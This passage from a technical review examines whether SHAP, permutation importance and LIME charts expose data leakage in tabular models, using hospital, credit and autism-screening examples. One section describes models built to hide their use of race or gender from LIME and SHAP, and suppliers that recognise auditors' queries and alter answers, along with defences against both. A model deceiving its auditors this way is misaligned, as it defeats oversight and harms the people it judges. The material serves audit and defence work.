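| Permute and relearn | Takes shuffled values | Yes | $2\beta^2\sum\delta_i^2$ |
| Condition and relearn | Takes new values that fit the rest of the row | Yes | $2\beta^2\sum\delta_i^2$ |

Hooker and colleagues regard condition-and-relearn as close to a gold standard because it keeps the rows realistic and retrains the model. They warn that relearning can also mislead, because adding a shuffled column sometimes improves a model's accuracy when the signal is weak.

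The choice of importance score can change a feature's rank in real data. In a random forest that predicted hourly bicycle rentals from 14 columns, Hooker and Mentch found that temperature ranked high under ordinary permutation importance but low under permute-and-relearn.

Drop-column importance gives a duplicated leak a score of zero, and by these formulas the other three scores are also zero. Ordinary permutation importance would still detect such a leak if the model used it.

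### Three ways to limit the replacement

Borgonovo and colleagues propose three scores that need no new outcome model. The first shuffles only the part of a column that the other columns cannot predict. It converts every column to a bell-shaped scale based on the rank of its values. It then predicts the column from the others, shuffles the prediction errors among the rows, adds them back to the predictions and converts the result to the original scale. The number of days in hospital exactly predicts the day of the discharge summary, so there are no errors to shuffle and patient A keeps a summary from day zero.

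The new rows provably follow the same distribution as the real ones if a Gaussian copula describes the columns, meaning that the columns follow a joint normal distribution once each is converted to a bell-shaped scale. A table full of yes/no diagnosis codes may not meet this condition.

The second approach uses the same scale but replaces the column with a knockoff, an artificial column designed to have the same relationships with the other columns as the original. The third builds on accumulated local effects (ALE) plots. It divides a column's range into short intervals and moves each row's value only to the edges of its interval. A leaked yes/no column can't be divided this way, so this approach suits numerical columns better.

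In the Boston regression, shuffling the column for large residential lots raised the squared error by about 220. The house values have a variance of 84, so the shuffled model was much worse than guessing the average price for every house. The first method lowered the column's score to 0.72, while knockoffs lowered it to 54. The first method also lowered the crime column's score from about 95 to 0.65, and property tax and highway access then became the most important columns.

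Both methods greatly reduced the inflated score, but one result was 75 times as large as the other. The true score is unknown, so the experiment cannot show which method came closer. A restricted score evidently depends heavily on how the analyst models the relationships between columns.

The researchers also repeated the ten-column simulation, where they could calculate the true restricted scores. The first two methods came close to those scores for the linear regression and the neural network but varied more for the random forest. One of the two ALE scores still gave the wrong values and ranking. The other gave $x_1$ and $x_2$ the same rank as $x_3$, $x_4$ and $x_5$, as if all the columns were independent.

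An auditor can check for extrapolation by plotting the model's predictions for the artificial rows next to those for the real ones, as Borgonovo and colleagues do. If the predictions for the artificial rows have a long tail of impossible prices, the scores rely on unreliable predictions.

### SHAP restricted to realistic rows

The equivalent remedy for SHAP is its observational version. Frye and colleagues show that this version gives the same explanation for any two models that agree on all real rows. In the ward example, it assigns 0.89 to the code and 0.09 to the ward for both models.

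They compared the two versions on simulated data in which the right explanation was known. The data had 10,000 rows and 20 columns. In a normal row, the values were either all close to 0 or all close to 1. In the 1% of rows that were outliers, the first five values were close to 0 and the rest were close to 1, or the reverse. A tree-based outlier detector found every outlier. A correct explanation had to give its five largest scores to the first five columns.

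Interventional SHAP failed for a quarter of the outliers when the columns had very little noise and for two thirds at the highest noise level. Observational SHAP made far fewer errors. The interventional version failed because it combined rows of zeros with rows of ones, which broke the pattern of normal rows and created new outliers.

Frye and colleagues propose two ways to estimate the averages that the observational version needs. One trains a neural network to generate realistic values for the missing columns. The other trains a surrogate model $g$ that sees only the known columns, with the rest marked as missing, and tries to match the original model's prediction. It minimises the average of

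$$\bigl[f(x)-g(x_S)\bigr]^2.$$

Under squared error the best possible guess is an average, so $g$ learns the observational value function.

The researchers tested both the generator and the surrogate on survey data with ten yes/no columns, where they could compute the correct averages directly. The squared error was 0.0634 with interventional replacement, 0.0536 with the generator and 0.0441 with the surrogate. The lowest achievable error was 0.0436. The surrogate needed about a tenth as many runs of the original model as the generator, but an auditor has to train a new surrogate for every model. *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* (Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics, 2023) argues that training the surrogate is harder than training the original model.

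Taufiq and colleagues propose a compromise called ManifoldShap. It draws replacement values as interventional SHAP does, then discards the rows that a classifier labels unrealistic. In the ward example, a perfect classifier would discard every row that pairs the code with another ward. Revealing the code would then always raise the prediction from 0.02 to 1, so the code would be credited with the full 0.98 and the ward would get no credit.

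### What realistic rows cost

Using only realistic replacement values makes explainers split credit between related features again. If a model uses only the days in hospital, observational SHAP still gives half the credit to the summary day. ManifoldShap does the same, because day nine is the only realistic summary day for a nine-day stay. When two features are less closely related, like the leak and proxy that agree in 90% of rows, every combination of their values occurs in real data, so ManifoldShap discards none of them and gives the interventional scores.

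Restricted permutation scores can also fall when features are correlated. In the ten-column simulation, the true restricted scores of $x_1$ and $x_2$ both drop from 0.167 to 0.033 as their correlation parameter rises from 0 to 0.9. They then rank below $x_7$, which scores 0.044, although their coefficients are twice as large. A leaked feature with one good proxy could fall in the ranking in the same way.

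All these methods also need an estimate of how the columns depend on one another. One simple approach groups rows with similar values in the other columns and shuffles only within each group. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (2025) warns that when a table has many columns, the groups must be wide to contain enough rows, and shuffling within wide groups can again create unrealistic rows. In the Boston data, splitting each of the twelve other columns into just two ranges would make 4,096 groups for 506 houses.

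ManifoldShap's classifier has a similar problem because, as Mase and colleagues note, there is no reliable way to tell exactly where real data end. Their method, Cohort Shapley, uses no artificial rows. It averages the model's existing predictions over real rows that resemble the one under study, so the auditor has to decide what counts as similar.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) recommends interventional SHAP as the default for tree models, and observational SHAP as a supplement when columns have a meaningful structural relationship. A leaked feature and its copies have this kind of relationship, so an auditor has reason to compute both.

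SHAP and feature importance charts may not test the unrealistic row that matters most in practice. If every past patient has a discharge summary, a row with a blank summary is off-manifold, meaning it doesn't fit the patterns in the past data. But when the hospital runs the model on the day of admission, every patient's summary will be blank. To see what the model will predict for these patients, an auditor has to blank the column and run the model.

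## Can a deliberately deceptive model produce a clean chart?

A chart can look clean because someone designed the model to pass an audit, not only because correlated columns, retraining or unrealistic rows hid a leak by accident. Researchers have shown that a model can base its decisions on a sensitive column such as race while LIME and SHAP rank that column low.

This is a different problem from leakage. Decision-makers are not supposed to use a sensitive column, often for legal reasons, but its values are available when the model makes a real prediction, unlike those of a leaked column. Most leaks are also accidental. A hospital team that mistakenly trains a model on discharge codes wants to find the error, because the model will fail on the ward.

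Deception becomes a concern when the model's supplier gains from a clean result. A company selling a model that predicts deaths might know that its high test score depends on discharge codes, and that the hospital would not buy the model if it found out. None of the experiments described here hid a leaked column, so they only show how well an auditor can uncover a hidden sensitive column.

### Checking the model for consistency

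*Unfooling Perturbation-Based Post Hoc Explainers* (Carmichael and Scheirer, 2023) presents a test for an auditor who can only send rows to a model and read its decisions. The test checks whether the model's decisions on the explainer's artificial rows are consistent with its decisions on similar real rows. If they aren't, the chart may not describe how the model treats real people.

The auditor first collects real rows and records the model's decision on each. For any new row, the test finds the 15 most similar real rows and separates those with the same decision as the new row from those with a different one. The new row's score is

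$$\frac{d_{\text{other}}}{d_{\text{same}}+d_{\text{other}}},$$

where $d_{\text{same}}$ and $d_{\text{other}}$ are the distances to the farthest neighbour in each group. An empty group counts as infinitely far away, so the score is 1 if all 15 neighbours got the same decision and 0 if none did.

The auditor then scores some held-back real rows and the explainer's artificial rows. To compare the two distributions, the auditor subtracts the artificial rows' average score from the real rows' average score. A large gap suggests that the model is deceptive.

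The researchers tried this on three datasets. On COMPAS, which holds records of Florida defendants and their predicted risk of reoffending, the deceptive models hid their use of race. On German Credit, which holds records of loan applicants, they hid their use of gender. On Communities and Crime, which holds census and police data on American communities, they hid their use of a community's racial make-up.

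| Dataset | LIME gap, honest model | LIME gap, deceptive models | SHAP gap, honest model | SHAP gap, deceptive models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS | 0.11 | 0.30 and 0.30 | −0.02 | 0.20 and 0.25 |
| German Credit | 0.07 | 0.18 | −0.05 | 0.12 |
| Communities and Crime | 0.09 | 0.12 and 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.13 and 0.12 |

With SHAP, any threshold between 0.00 and 0.12 separates all five deceptive models from all three honest ones. With LIME, only a threshold between 0.11 and 0.12 does. The LIME range is about as wide as the standard deviation of the results over ten repeats. The researchers also found it using models they already knew to be honest or deceptive, whereas an auditor would have to choose the threshold in advance.

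SHAP was easier to defend because its artificial rows are more realistic. Many of LIME's noisy rows aren't close to any real row, so even a non-deceptive model's predictions on them can look inconsistent.

The same scores can also repair an explanation. The defence discards artificial rows with low scores, generates new ones until it has enough, then runs LIME or SHAP as usual. On COMPAS, this brought race back among the most important columns. In one LIME test, a measure of how well the explanations matched the columns the model used rose from 0.10 to 0.31, the same as for the honest model. The repair worked less well for one of the deceptive models on Communities and Crime. With LIME, the sensitive column appeared more often in second place but not in first, although the test still flagged the model.

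The method needs little data. On COMPAS, it worked almost as well with 10% of the real rows, and its results stabilized after about 1,000 artificial rows. But realistic rows can be hard to collect, and a supplier may charge for every query. Carmichael and Scheirer did not test a model that deceives only some of the time, which would be harder to catch.

A model that wasn't built to deceive could also fail the test. The models in these experiments followed simple rules based on one or two columns, but a model trained on real records may accidentally make inconsistent predictions on unrealistic rows, like the tree that checked for the cancer ward before the palliative-care code. A large gap is a reason to distrust the chart, but it doesn't prove that anyone meant to deceive.

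### Multiplying LIME by SHAP

*SHLIME* (Chauhan, Duguet and colleagues, 2025) tried a simpler defence, which multiplies each column's LIME score by its SHAP score because the two methods fail in different ways. The researchers rated the sophistication of deceptive models from 0 to 1. SHAP's explanations deteriorated gradually from about 0.5, while LIME's held up until about 0.75 and then deteriorated sharply.

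On COMPAS, the only dataset in the study, the combined method's explanation accuracy stayed above 0.8 until the deceptive models reached about 0.75, then declined gradually. However, the researchers had designed these models to deceive LIME or SHAP alone, and they acknowledge that a fair comparison would need models designed to deceive the combined method. They also did not test how well the combined method explains ordinary models.

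Multiplying the LIME and SHAP scores also causes problems. If either score for a column is zero, the product is zero, however high the other score is. The researchers describe SHAP values as lying between 0 and 1, but SHAP values can be negative, and two negative scores multiply to a positive one. Multiplication would also make a duplicated leak harder to see. If LIME and SHAP each divide the credit evenly among twelve columns, each column's product is 1/144 of what a single column would get.

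### Explaining the model from its past decisions

A third defence, *Rule of Thumb* (Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues, 2026), explains a model using only real rows and the decisions the model has already made on them. It fits a simple model that predicts those decisions by adding up a contribution from each column, and that contribution is the column's attribution. During fitting, it repeatedly hides a random selection of columns so that the contributions give a reasonable estimate whichever columns are known.

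The method was tested on deceptive models for criminal justice and lending. In all ten experiments, it ranked the hidden sensitive column first in more than 89% of explanations, and in six it did so every time. LIME and SHAP ranked that column first in 5% or less of explanations in all but one case. The method also did much better than SHLIME, and the auditor doesn't need to query the model to use it.

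But the method measures how well a column predicts the model's decisions, not whether the model uses it. Like observational SHAP, it can therefore assign importance to a leaked column that was never an input to the model.

Duplicated leaks also lose credit under this method, though more slowly than under SHAP. Suppose the model is linear, its other columns are independent of the leak, and fitting minimises squared error. If each column stays visible with probability $p$, each of $m$ identical columns gets

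$$\frac{1}{1-p+mp}$$

of the score that a single column would get. With $p=0.5$ and twelve copies, this is 1/6.5. In the earlier example, where the leak's total score was 0.60, each copy would score 0.09 instead of SHAP's 0.05. The copies would rank below the legitimate columns at 0.15 and 0.12 but above the one at 0.08.

### How much data it takes to check an explanation

Sometimes the supplier produces the explanations as well as the predictions. For example, an applicant might receive a refusal with a list of reasons. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) ask how many such cases an auditor would need in order to check whether the explanations match the model. The auditor sees only a random sample of rows, with the model's prediction and the supplier's explanation for each.

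In this framework, an explanation consists of a simple rule and a region around the row being explained, in which the rule is supposed to match the model. The auditor can test the rule only on other sampled rows that fall inside the region. If each region contains 1% of the population, a sample of 1,000 rows puts about ten in each. If each region contains one person in a million, the auditor will hardly ever find a second row to compare.

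The researchers turn this into a theorem. Let $\lambda$ be the share of the population in the smallest region and $\varepsilon$ the larger of the auditor's two error tolerances. For any checking procedure, there is a model and a set of explanations for which the auditor reaches an inaccurate estimate at least a third of the time, unless the sample contains more than

$$\frac{c_0}{\varepsilon\,\lambda^{\,1-c_1\varepsilon}}$$

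rows, where $c_0$ and $c_1$ are constants. For small $\varepsilon$, the requirement grows roughly in proportion to $1/\lambda$. A second theorem gives a procedure that succeeds with a number of rows that also grows as $1/\lambda$, so the size of the regions is what makes checking easy or hard.

The region that an explanation covers can be extremely small when there are many columns. In one constructed example, the data lie on three nested spheres, and the model separates the middle sphere from the other two. For a point on the outer sphere, any linear explanation that covers a ball around the point either gets at least a sixth of the rows in its region wrong or covers at most $3^{1-d}$ of the population, where $d$ is the number of columns. With 20 columns, that limit is about one row in 1.2 billion.

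This is a worst case, and many tables are easier to audit. The lower bound assumes that some column's exact values almost never repeat, as with precise body weight, so it does not cover a table of only yes/no diagnosis codes. The researchers also say that auditors can check explanations from Anchors, a method that finds ranges of values within which the prediction rarely changes, when the table has few columns.

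Their framework covers LIME, but they say it does not cover methods based on Shapley values. A SHAP explanation has no obvious region or local rule to check. The theorems therefore don't show whether SHAP explanations are hard or easy to audit.

Cryptographic proofs might offer another way to check a supplier's explanations. *ExpProof* (2025) proposes them for confidential models. Similar proofs exist for fairness audits, but they require the supplier's cooperation.

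### What changes when the auditor has more access

Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that auditors need more access to the model, perhaps including its training data. In *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, Cen and Alur (2024) compare access to the training data, the training procedure, the model's untrained structure and the trained model. They argue that auditors should at least be able to query the trained model, because the same data or procedure can produce many models that behave differently.

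They also claim that the results of such queries are guaranteed to reflect how the system behaves in practice. This is true only if the auditor and the users get answers from the same model. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study a supplier that recognises the auditor's queries and changes its answers, and they point out that auditors often have to announce an audit in advance.

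An auditor can compare the supplier's answers with labelled data that the auditor has collected independently, and suspect manipulation if too many are wrong. The data must stay private, because a supplier that knows what the auditor expects can always choose answers that look both fair and accurate.

The defence worked only partly. In experiments with census records and photographs of celebrities, suppliers could hide a gap of 10 to 20 percentage points between two groups' rates of favourable predictions. Even when the auditor had 5,000 queries, a supplier could still hide some of the gap in three of the four plotted settings. On a hard task, even an honest model makes many mistakes, so a dishonest supplier can change some answers without arousing suspicion. These experiments measured unfairness between groups, not attributions, but an auditor computing SHAP values from a supplier's answers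 would have the same reason to doubt those answers.

Auditors who can't query a model sometimes train an imitation from its recorded decisions and explain that instead. Rawal and colleagues did this for Amazon's product rankings, training two random forests with different settings. Both matched Amazon's choices with 69% accuracy, but SHAP ranked the columns differently for each, so a supplier could dismiss an unwelcome finding as a quirk of the imitation.

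Retraining the model on its original data is a stronger approach. *Access Denied* (Zaccour, Binns and Rocher, 2025) tested it by simulating audits of two models, one predicting reoffending among 25,835 people on parole and the other predicting public health insurance among 221,702 people. In one scenario, auditors had individual records but no access to the model or its outputs. They knew the model's type and settings, so they trained their own version on 70% of their records and measured racial disparities on the other 30%.

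These audits were as reliable as audits using the real model's outputs when both measured disparities on the same number of people. But most of the records went into training, so the auditors needed more of them, about 160% more in the parole study. When the most important columns were missing, auditors could conclude that a highly biased model was fair. Synthetic records, which imitate real people's data to protect privacy, also hid disparities. Like Garcia Bourrée and colleagues, the researchers measured fairness, so the study does not show how reliably retraining finds leaks.

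Retraining is well suited to finding leaks, though, because a leak is a fault in the data, and any accurate model trained on the same columns is likely to exploit it. Without relying on the supplier's answers, a hospital that holds the training data can find out when staff entered each column, train its own model, and test how much the model's accuracy depends on discharge codes. The hospital should use its own records where it can, since a dishonest supplier could also tamper with the data it hands over.

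The hospital still can't use the retrained model to prove what the supplied model does. To do that, it has to run the supplied model, preferably on its own computers so that the supplier can't switch models during the audit. Running the model locally doesn't remove a deception built into it. But if the retrained model matches the supplier's accuracy only when it uses the discharge codes, the hospital has good reason to question a chart that ranks those codes near the bottom.

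## Which leaks leave no large bar even when the attributions are correct?

A chart can also miss a leak when the supplier is honest and every SHAP value is correct. Some leaks come from the way developers divided the rows, not from any column. Others are in a column, but its name doesn't suggest a leak, or the leak affects too few rows to raise the column's average importance.

### Leaks between rows

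Suppose a hospital's table contains two copies of some patients' records, and a random split puts one copy in the training data and the other in the test data. The model can predict the outcome for the second copy by memorizing the first. If it predicts correctly for 80% of new patients and all copied patients, and 10% of the test rows are copies, its measured accuracy is 82%.

SHAP values depend on the model, the row being explained and the background data. If an auditor deleted the copies from the test set, the measured accuracy would fall to 80%, but the SHAP values of the remaining rows would not change. Training on copied rows can change the model, but the attribution then goes to features that distinguish one patient from another, such as age, weight and blood pressure, which are all legitimate inputs.

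The copies don't have to be exact. In *Estimating blood pressure from the electrocardiogram*, researchers used 280 measurements from each heart recording to estimate the patient's blood pressure. When they split the data by patient, the estimates had a correlation of 0.29 to 0.37 with the true values. When they split by recording, so that one patient could appear in both the training and test sets, a random forest reached 0.59 for systolic pressure and 0.63 for diastolic. The researchers suggest that the models were picking up patterns specific to each person. A SHAP chart of the leaky model would correctly list only heart measurements.

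Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, tested how much such leaks change a model, using ridge regression on four sets of brain scans to predict age, attention problems and scores on a reasoning test. Repeating 20% of the subjects raised the correlation between predicted and true values by 0.06 to 0.29. Yet the leaky models' coefficients had a median correlation of 0.74 to 0.93 with those of the clean models, depending on the dataset and the outcome. In a linear model, bar length is proportional to coefficient size, so the two charts would look fairly similar.

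Duplicates can even make a chart look more trustworthy. Yin, Lu and Mei (2026), in *Explainable deep learning for healthcare workforce attrition*, trained a neural network on 1,676 synthetic employee records to predict who would leave their job. They repeated the analysis on a related dataset of 1,470 records and found that four of the top five columns on the SHAP chart were the same, which they took as support for their explanations. Three months later, they published a *Correction* (2026). Apart from relabelled jobs, departments and outcomes, the larger dataset consisted of the same 1,470 records, with 206 of them included twice, so both charts were based on largely the same data.

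The correction also fixed a leak in the training procedure, in which the researchers had decided when to stop training using rows that they later used for evaluation. Without this leak, the share of leavers that the network identified in cross-validation fell from 0.764 to 0.643. The abstract lists the same main columns before and after, but this is little evidence of how such a leak affects SHAP, because the leak did not affect the study's separate test split.

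### Artificial rows made before the split

When an outcome is rare, developers often add artificial examples of it. A common method, SMOTE, creates each new row by blending two similar real ones. If a developer does this before splitting the data, an artificial training row may closely resemble a real test row.

Eltawil, Byham-Gray and colleagues (2026), in *Comment on Iacobescu et al. Evaluating Binary Classifiers for Cardiovascular Disease Prediction*, found this error in a study that reported 99% accuracy in identifying people with heart disease. The study had expanded 306,939 survey records to 472,485 before splitting them. Its best model classified each person by the two most similar training rows, so near-copies were especially helpful to it.

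When Eltawil and colleagues rebuilt the procedure, this kind of model reached 92% accuracy, but only 77% when they split the data first. Memorised rows probably don't explain the whole drop, because logistic regression fell further, from 85% to 68%, although it is much less able to memorise individual rows. The original procedure had also balanced the test set and removed rows that disagreed with their neighbours, which made the test easier for every model.

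### Five kinds of leakage compared

Developers can also leak information by fitting a preprocessing step to the whole table before splitting it. In *Not All Data Leakage Is Equal*, Ankit Sharma compared four such leaks with duplicated rows, using logistic regression, nearest neighbours and random forests on eight datasets. Each leaky model had a clean counterpart trained on the same split, and five splits per dataset gave 600 comparisons.

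The four steps were rescaling the columns, filling missing values with the column's median, selecting the columns most strongly related to the outcome, and target encoding, which replaces each category with the average outcome of its rows. For the duplicates, Sharma copied 20% of the test rows into the training data. The table gives the change in AUROC in percentage points, so a 2-point increase would raise a score from 0.90 to 0.92.

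| Leak | Average change | 95% interval | Largest increase on one dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target encoding | +2.42 | 0.62 to 4.89 | 9.79 |
| Column selection | +1.93 | 0.63 to 3.39 | 5.11 |
| Duplicated rows | +1.52 | 0.40 to 2.80 | 4.82 |
| Rescaling | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Filling gaps | −0.11 | −0.28 to 0.02 | 0.14 |

Rescaling and filling in missing values had little effect because neither uses outcomes. A test patient's weight slightly changes the average weight, but that change gives the model almost no information about whether the patient died.

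Column selection does use the outcomes. Sharma added at least 150 columns of random noise to each dataset and kept at most 25 columns. Some noise columns happen to match the outcomes in the whole table, including the test rows, so they seem to predict well. In a real table, these columns would have ordinary names and might get ordinary bars. Rosenblatt and colleagues found that this leak changed their models' coefficients more than repeated subjects did. The median correlation with the clean model's coefficients was only 0.39 to 0.72. But an auditor who has only the leaky model can't make this comparison.

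The effects also depended on the model. Duplicates raised the random forest's AUROC by 2.55 points and logistic regression's by 0.65, since a forest can fit individual rows more closely. Column selection raised logistic regression's AUROC by about 2.5 points but the forest's by only 0.74, perhaps because a forest can ignore many useless columns. Sharma did not test gradient boosting or compute attributions. Several datasets were so easy that the clean models already scored above 0.98, so leakage could not raise their scores much.

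*Which Leakage Types Matter?* (Roth, 2026) reached similar conclusions from leakage experiments on a much larger collection of 2,047 datasets. Preprocessing that didn't use the outcome never raised average AUROC by more than 0.001 in the nine conditions reported, while target encoding raised it by 0.021 on the 1,208 datasets with categorical features. Duplicates again helped flexible models most. As duplicates rose from 5% to 30%, the gap in inflation between an unrestricted decision tree and logistic regression grew from 0.011 to 0.064.

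Roth also measured the effect of choosing between models by test score. Picking the best of ten configurations this way raised the AUROC by 0.040 compared with picking one at random. Part of this gain is real, because some configurations are better than others, and the rest is luck on the test rows. A feature-importance chart of the chosen model can't show how many others the developer tried.

### Target encoding and rare categories

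Target encoding replaces each category with its average outcome, which is useful for columns with many categories, such as postal codes. If three of the ten patients from one postal code died, that postal code is replaced with 0.30. A developer who computes these averages before splitting the data puts each test patient's own outcome into one of the model's inputs.

The leak is worse when categories are rare. In a category with $c$ rows, each patient's outcome has a weight of $1/c$ in the average. Suppose a fraction $q$ of patients die and the category has nothing to do with it. The outcome then has a variance of $q(1-q)$, and the average has a variance of $q(1-q)/c$. Their covariance comes only from the patient's own outcome and is also $q(1-q)/c$. The correlation between the encoded column and the outcome is therefore

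$$\frac{q(1-q)/c}{\sqrt{q(1-q)}\,\sqrt{q(1-q)/c}}=\frac{1}{\sqrt{c}}.$$

So a meaningless column has a correlation of 0.71 with the outcome when each category has two rows, 0.45 with five rows and 0.14 with fifty.

Sharma tested this with logistic regression and randomly assigned categories. AUROC rose by 5.87 points with about two rows per category, 2.87 with five, 1.24 with ten, 0.84 with twenty and 0.61 with fifty. The categories were random, so all of the increase came from the leak.

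With rare categories, the encoded column could get a long bar on a SHAP chart. But it would be labeled "postal code", and a reader could easily believe that where people live affects their health. Asking when staff recorded the postal code wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the original column is available when a patient arrives and the fault is in how the developer calculated the numbers that replaced it.

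Computing the averages from training rows alone keeps test outcomes out of the column, but each training patient's average still includes that patient's own outcome. The model may then rely too much on the column and perform worse on new patients. *CatBoost* (2017) introduces a tree-boosting program designed to avoid this problem and shows that leaving each row out of its own average does not always prevent it.

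Its example is a column with the same category in every row. Suppose 20 of 100 training patients died. Each patient's encoded value is the death rate among the other 99, which is 19/99 (0.192) for patients who died and 20/99 (0.202) for survivors. A tree can separate the two groups perfectly with one split, although the original column contains no information. New patients all get 0.200, so the split is useless for them. A SHAP chart computed on the training rows would put this column first.

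CatBoost avoids the problem by shuffling the training rows and computing each row's average from earlier rows only. *TabPrep* (2026) splits the training data into parts and encodes each part using outcomes from the others.

### A strong leak in a few rows

A leak can also sit in a single column, with no duplicates or proxies, and still get a short bar because it affects few rows. Suppose a hospital model adds up each column's effect on the log-odds of death (the logarithm of the probability of dying divided by the probability of surviving). A leaked flag is present in 2% of rows and adds 3.0 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by about 20 and would raise a 2% risk of death to 29%. If every patient's risk were 2% without the flag, the flagged patients would account for 23% of predicted deaths.

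The flag's average contribution is $3.0\times0.02=0.06$. A patient with the flag therefore has a SHAP value of $3.0-0.06=2.94$, and a patient without it has −0.06. The mean absolute SHAP is

$$0.02(2.94)+0.98(0.06)=2\times3.0\times0.02\times0.98\approx0.12.$$

An ordinary column, such as a standardised blood test, might by comparison follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and have a coefficient of 0.5. Its values lie on average $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.80, from their mean, so its mean absolute SHAP is about 0.40 and its bar is more than three times as long as the flag's.

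| Share of rows with the flag | Mean absolute SHAP | Largest value in a single row |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 10% | 0.54 | 2.70 |
| 2% | 0.12 | 2.94 |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 3.00 |

As the flag becomes rarer, its bar shrinks but its largest value grows. To match the blood test's bar at 2%, the flag would need to add about 10 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by more than 20,000.

The sizes of the bars depend heavily on how the chart summarises the rows. *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures* (2020) describes mean absolute SHAP as a heuristic. *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) derives a rule in which a column's importance on the log-odds scale is proportional to its coefficient times its standard deviation. By that rule, the flag would score 0.42 and the blood test 0.50, nearly the same. But the rule only holds when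 comparing columns whose distributions have the same shape. A few large values raise a standard deviation much more than they raise an average of absolute values. An auditor could get the 0.42 and 0.50 by squaring each column's SHAP values, averaging the squares and taking the square root.

The size of the bars also depends on the chart's scale. Take a model in which a patient with an average blood test and no flag has a 2% risk. If the chart measures changes in probability instead of log-odds, the flag scores about 0.011 and the blood test about 0.010.

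Columns that are mostly empty can have the same problem. Developers often fill gaps with the column's average, a practice that *Explainability of Machine Learning Models under Missing Data* (2024) analyses for linear models. The column's SHAP value is then zero in every filled-in row. Suppose staff record a leaked test result for only 5% of patients, and its coefficient is 2.0, four times that of the blood test. Its mean absolute SHAP is $0.05\times2.0\times0.80=0.08$.

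Other columns can push a rare leak further down the ranking. *Interval-valued SHAP in Tree-Based Models* (2026) examines how SHAP can give credit to useless columns with many distinct values. The summary proposed in *φ-Table* (2025), like SHAP's default bar chart, leaves out the lowest-ranked columns, which could include the leak.

### Looking at single rows

The flag is easy to see in a plot that shows each row's SHAP value as a dot. In a table of 10,000 patients, about 200 dots would lie at 2.94, far from the rest. The blood test's largest SHAP value would be around 2, and only one or two patients would have values that high.

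A column's SHAP value for a single row can be much larger than its average. In Yin and colleagues' study, low job involvement added 2.45 to the log-odds for one employee who left, although that column's mean absolute SHAP was below 0.90. A paper on factory testing in the conference volume *Artificial Intelligence* (2021) notes that because defects are rare, a measurement that predicts some of them very well may hardly show in an overall ranking. The researchers therefore looked for useful columns in the explanations of individual products.

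Plots of individual rows often sort columns by mean absolute SHAP and show only the top ones, as Yin and colleagues' plot did. An auditor looking for rare leaks should include every column or sort by the largest absolute SHAP value. This sort will also bring up legitimate columns, such as one recording a rare but deadly disease, so someone still has to judge each one.

The auditor also has to compute SHAP values for enough rows. If one row in a thousand has the flag, a random sample of 1,000 rows has a 37% chance of containing no flagged patient. The flag's largest absolute SHAP value in such a sample would be only 0.003.

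## Do people recognise a leak that the chart does show?

Readers can miss a leaked feature even when it ranks first on a chart under its own name, because its close tie to the outcome makes it seem like a sensible predictor. For example, a doctor could explain why respiratory failure predicts death in hospital. To judge whether the feature is leaked, though, the reader needs to know whether the hospital knew about the respiratory failure when the model had to make its prediction, and a SHAP chart doesn't contain that information.

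### Diagnosis codes that make medical sense

A list of leaks can look reasonable, as it does for the hospital-death models that Ramadan and colleagues trained on the records of 180,640 patients who went to one Boston hospital between 2008 and 2019. The models' only inputs were billing codes that become final after discharge.

The researchers ranked the codes by Gini importance and gain, and also by odds ratio in their third model, a logistic regression. Like SHAP, these scores give the reader a list of column names to judge. An odds ratio is the factor by which a code multiplies the odds of death if all other codes stay the same. The table shows six of the 20 codes with the highest odds ratios. Its last column gives the predicted risk for a patient whose risk would be 2% without the code.

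| Code | Odds ratio | 95% interval | Risk with the code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subdural haemorrhage with deep coma | 390 | 29 to 5,284 | 89% |
| Cardiac arrest | 220 | 160 to 302 | 82% |
| Brain death | 113 | 13 to 948 | 70% |
| Palliative care | 98 | 83 to 116 | 67% |
| Transient visual loss | 96 | 46 to 203 | 66% |
| Acute maxillary sinusitis | 37 | 12 to 112 | 43% |

The codes for brain death and palliative care are easy to recognise as leaks. Cardiac arrest is less obvious because it is a good reason to expect a patient to die. Some patients arrive after a cardiac arrest and others have one on their sixth day in hospital, but the final record contains the same code for both. Acute respiratory failure is just as ambiguous, and it ranked fourth in the random forest and second in XGBoost, where it ranked above palliative care.

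Ramadan and colleagues describe an imaginary patient who arrives with unexplained abdominal pain. Doctors diagnose appendicitis, then the patient develops septic shock, has a cardiac arrest and dies. On the first day, only the abdominal pain is known. A model trained on the final codes is given the whole sequence, and every step in it is a medically sound predictor of death.

Other codes on the list make little medical sense. A sinus infection should not raise a patient's risk of death from 2% to 43%. The researchers note that some of the codes are rare diagnoses that happened to be more common among the patients who died. A reader could reasonably dismiss the sinusitis code as noise and miss that it, too, was finalised only after discharge.

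It is also hard to reject all diagnosis codes, because some diagnoses are available early. Clinicians know about a broken limb or a burn soon after the patient arrives, and codes for chronic conditions such as diabetes often carry over from earlier visits. However, the database contains only the final codes, with no history of changes, so a reader can't use it to tell early diagnoses from late ones.

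Ramadan and colleagues found such codes in 37 of the 92 published single-admission studies they reviewed. To choose the studies, they searched Google Scholar for prediction models built on this database or its predecessor and started with those cited most per year.

The review recorded which studies used the codes, but not whether the researchers had ranked the inputs or how they interpreted the ranking. It therefore shows that researchers often accept these codes as inputs, but not how many saw a leaked code on a chart and approved it. Ramadan and colleagues suspect the error is at least as common in private hospital data, though they acknowledge that their study provides no evidence of this.

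### An autism label computed from the model's inputs

*Label leakage unmasked* (Ben Ammar and Karamti, 2026) audits two public datasets that researchers use to train autism-screening models. One covers 1,054 toddlers and the other 6,075 older children and adults. Each row contains the answers to a ten-item questionnaire, a total score, a few personal details and a label for autistic traits. Earlier studies used the answers as inputs and reported accuracies above 95%.

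The dataset's creators derived the label from the score, not from a doctor's diagnosis, and the score comes from the answers. In the toddler data, the label was positive in every row with a score above 3 and negative in every other row. In the older group, nobody who scored below 6 had a positive label, but 1,076 of the 2,880 people who scored 6 or more had a negative one.

The researchers compared models with three sets of inputs.

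| Inputs | Best average AUROC |
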